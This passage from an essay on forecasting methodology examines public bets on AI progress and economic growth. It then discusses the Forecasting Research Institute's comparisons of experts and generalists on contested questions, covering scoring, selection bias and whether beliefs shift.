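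Marcus and Brundage took the tasks for their bet from two of Marcus's earlier essays. They left out physical tasks, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, because progress in hardware was unpredictable and Brundage had followed robotics less closely. That was reasonable for a bet, but a study of experts and generalists would lose some of the questions most likely to show a difference in knowledge if it left out every subject that one side knew less about.

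A panel that Marcus and Brundage both accept will decide the result and will have broad discretion. The suggested limit for each task is about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort. Although the two men had negotiated the terms carefully, they later relaxed the task of converting mathematical proofs into a form that software can check, after Daniel Litt raised concerns about it.

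The threshold also discards a lot of information, because an AI that did seven tasks would settle the bet in the same way as one that did none. Marcus and Brundage place four of the tasks at the limits of what the most proficient humans can do, so an AI must do at least two of those to reach eight.

The odds show little about what Marcus believes. Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, so the terms favour him only if he thinks AI has more than a 91% chance of doing eight tasks. They favour Marcus if he thinks the chance is anything lower, and a note warns readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Without his probability, nobody can calculate a Brier score for him. Both have also promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so only the choice of charity depends on the result.

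*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records a bet with a similar limitation. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one partner staked $240,000 that it wouldn't. Growth is measured only from the previous peak, so recovery from a recession doesn't count. The odds suggest that one side puts the chance above 20% and the other below it, but they don't show how far apart the two estimates are.

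Stating both probabilities solves this problem. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt gives a crash about a 25% chance and Marcus (a different Marcus) gives it about 4%. The squared difference between their forecasts is 0.044, slightly more than in the example with forecasts of 10% and 30%. They defined a crash by the revenues of three prominent AI companies, and Marcus thought that if he lost, it would probably be because of something like fraud at one of them. So even when both sides accept the criteria, a bet can be decided by something neither side was arguing about.

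When one side writes all the terms of a bet, the other can only accept or refuse. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* set the tasks and criteria in advance, including having a robot unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. People who expected rapid progress in software but not in robotics had good reason to decline, so their refusal would be weak evidence about their confidence in AI.

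### Limits of contested questions

Choosing questions on which the groups disagree makes them look further apart than they usually are. Suppose experts and generalists agree on 180 of 200 questions, and the experts lead by an average of 0.04 on the other 20. Their average lead over all 200 is 0.004. The larger figure is better for judging who is right when the groups disagree, but the smaller one measures how much accuracy someone would lose by consulting generalists instead of experts on AI in general.

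The organisers may also mistake noise for disagreement. With only five people in each group, the averages on some questions will differ by chance, and organisers who select the questions with the largest differences will include many of these. One remedy is to split each group at random, use one half's forecasts to choose the questions, and score only the other half. This needs more participants than either of the institute's studies of cruxes had.

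A set of contested questions also leaves out mistakes that both groups share. If both groups give a 5% chance to a development that then happens, the comparison omits it, though it may be the most important development that either group missed.

The Forecasting Research Institute has few cruxes, and the answers to many of them may be correlated. For example, it points out that METR is more likely to find power-seeking if AI can independently write and deploy new AI systems. The institute doesn't know how strong these correlations are, so it can't say how much several answers together would change anyone's forecast.

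People may not change their minds as they predicted, either. Between two surveys in the conditional trees study, one superforecaster's estimate of extinction risk rose from 1% to 4.2%, although none of the long-range questions had come due. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through scenarios may have caused such changes. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such collaborations, about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated.

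The Forecasting Research Institute could survey its participants again once the 2030 questions resolve. It has already published their conditional forecasts, labelled by camp, in its *adversarial-collab* files, so other researchers could compare what participants said they would believe with what they then believe. The short-run scores should also show by then which camp understood the 2020s better. The institute leaves open how much that should affect trust in that camp's forecasts for 2100.
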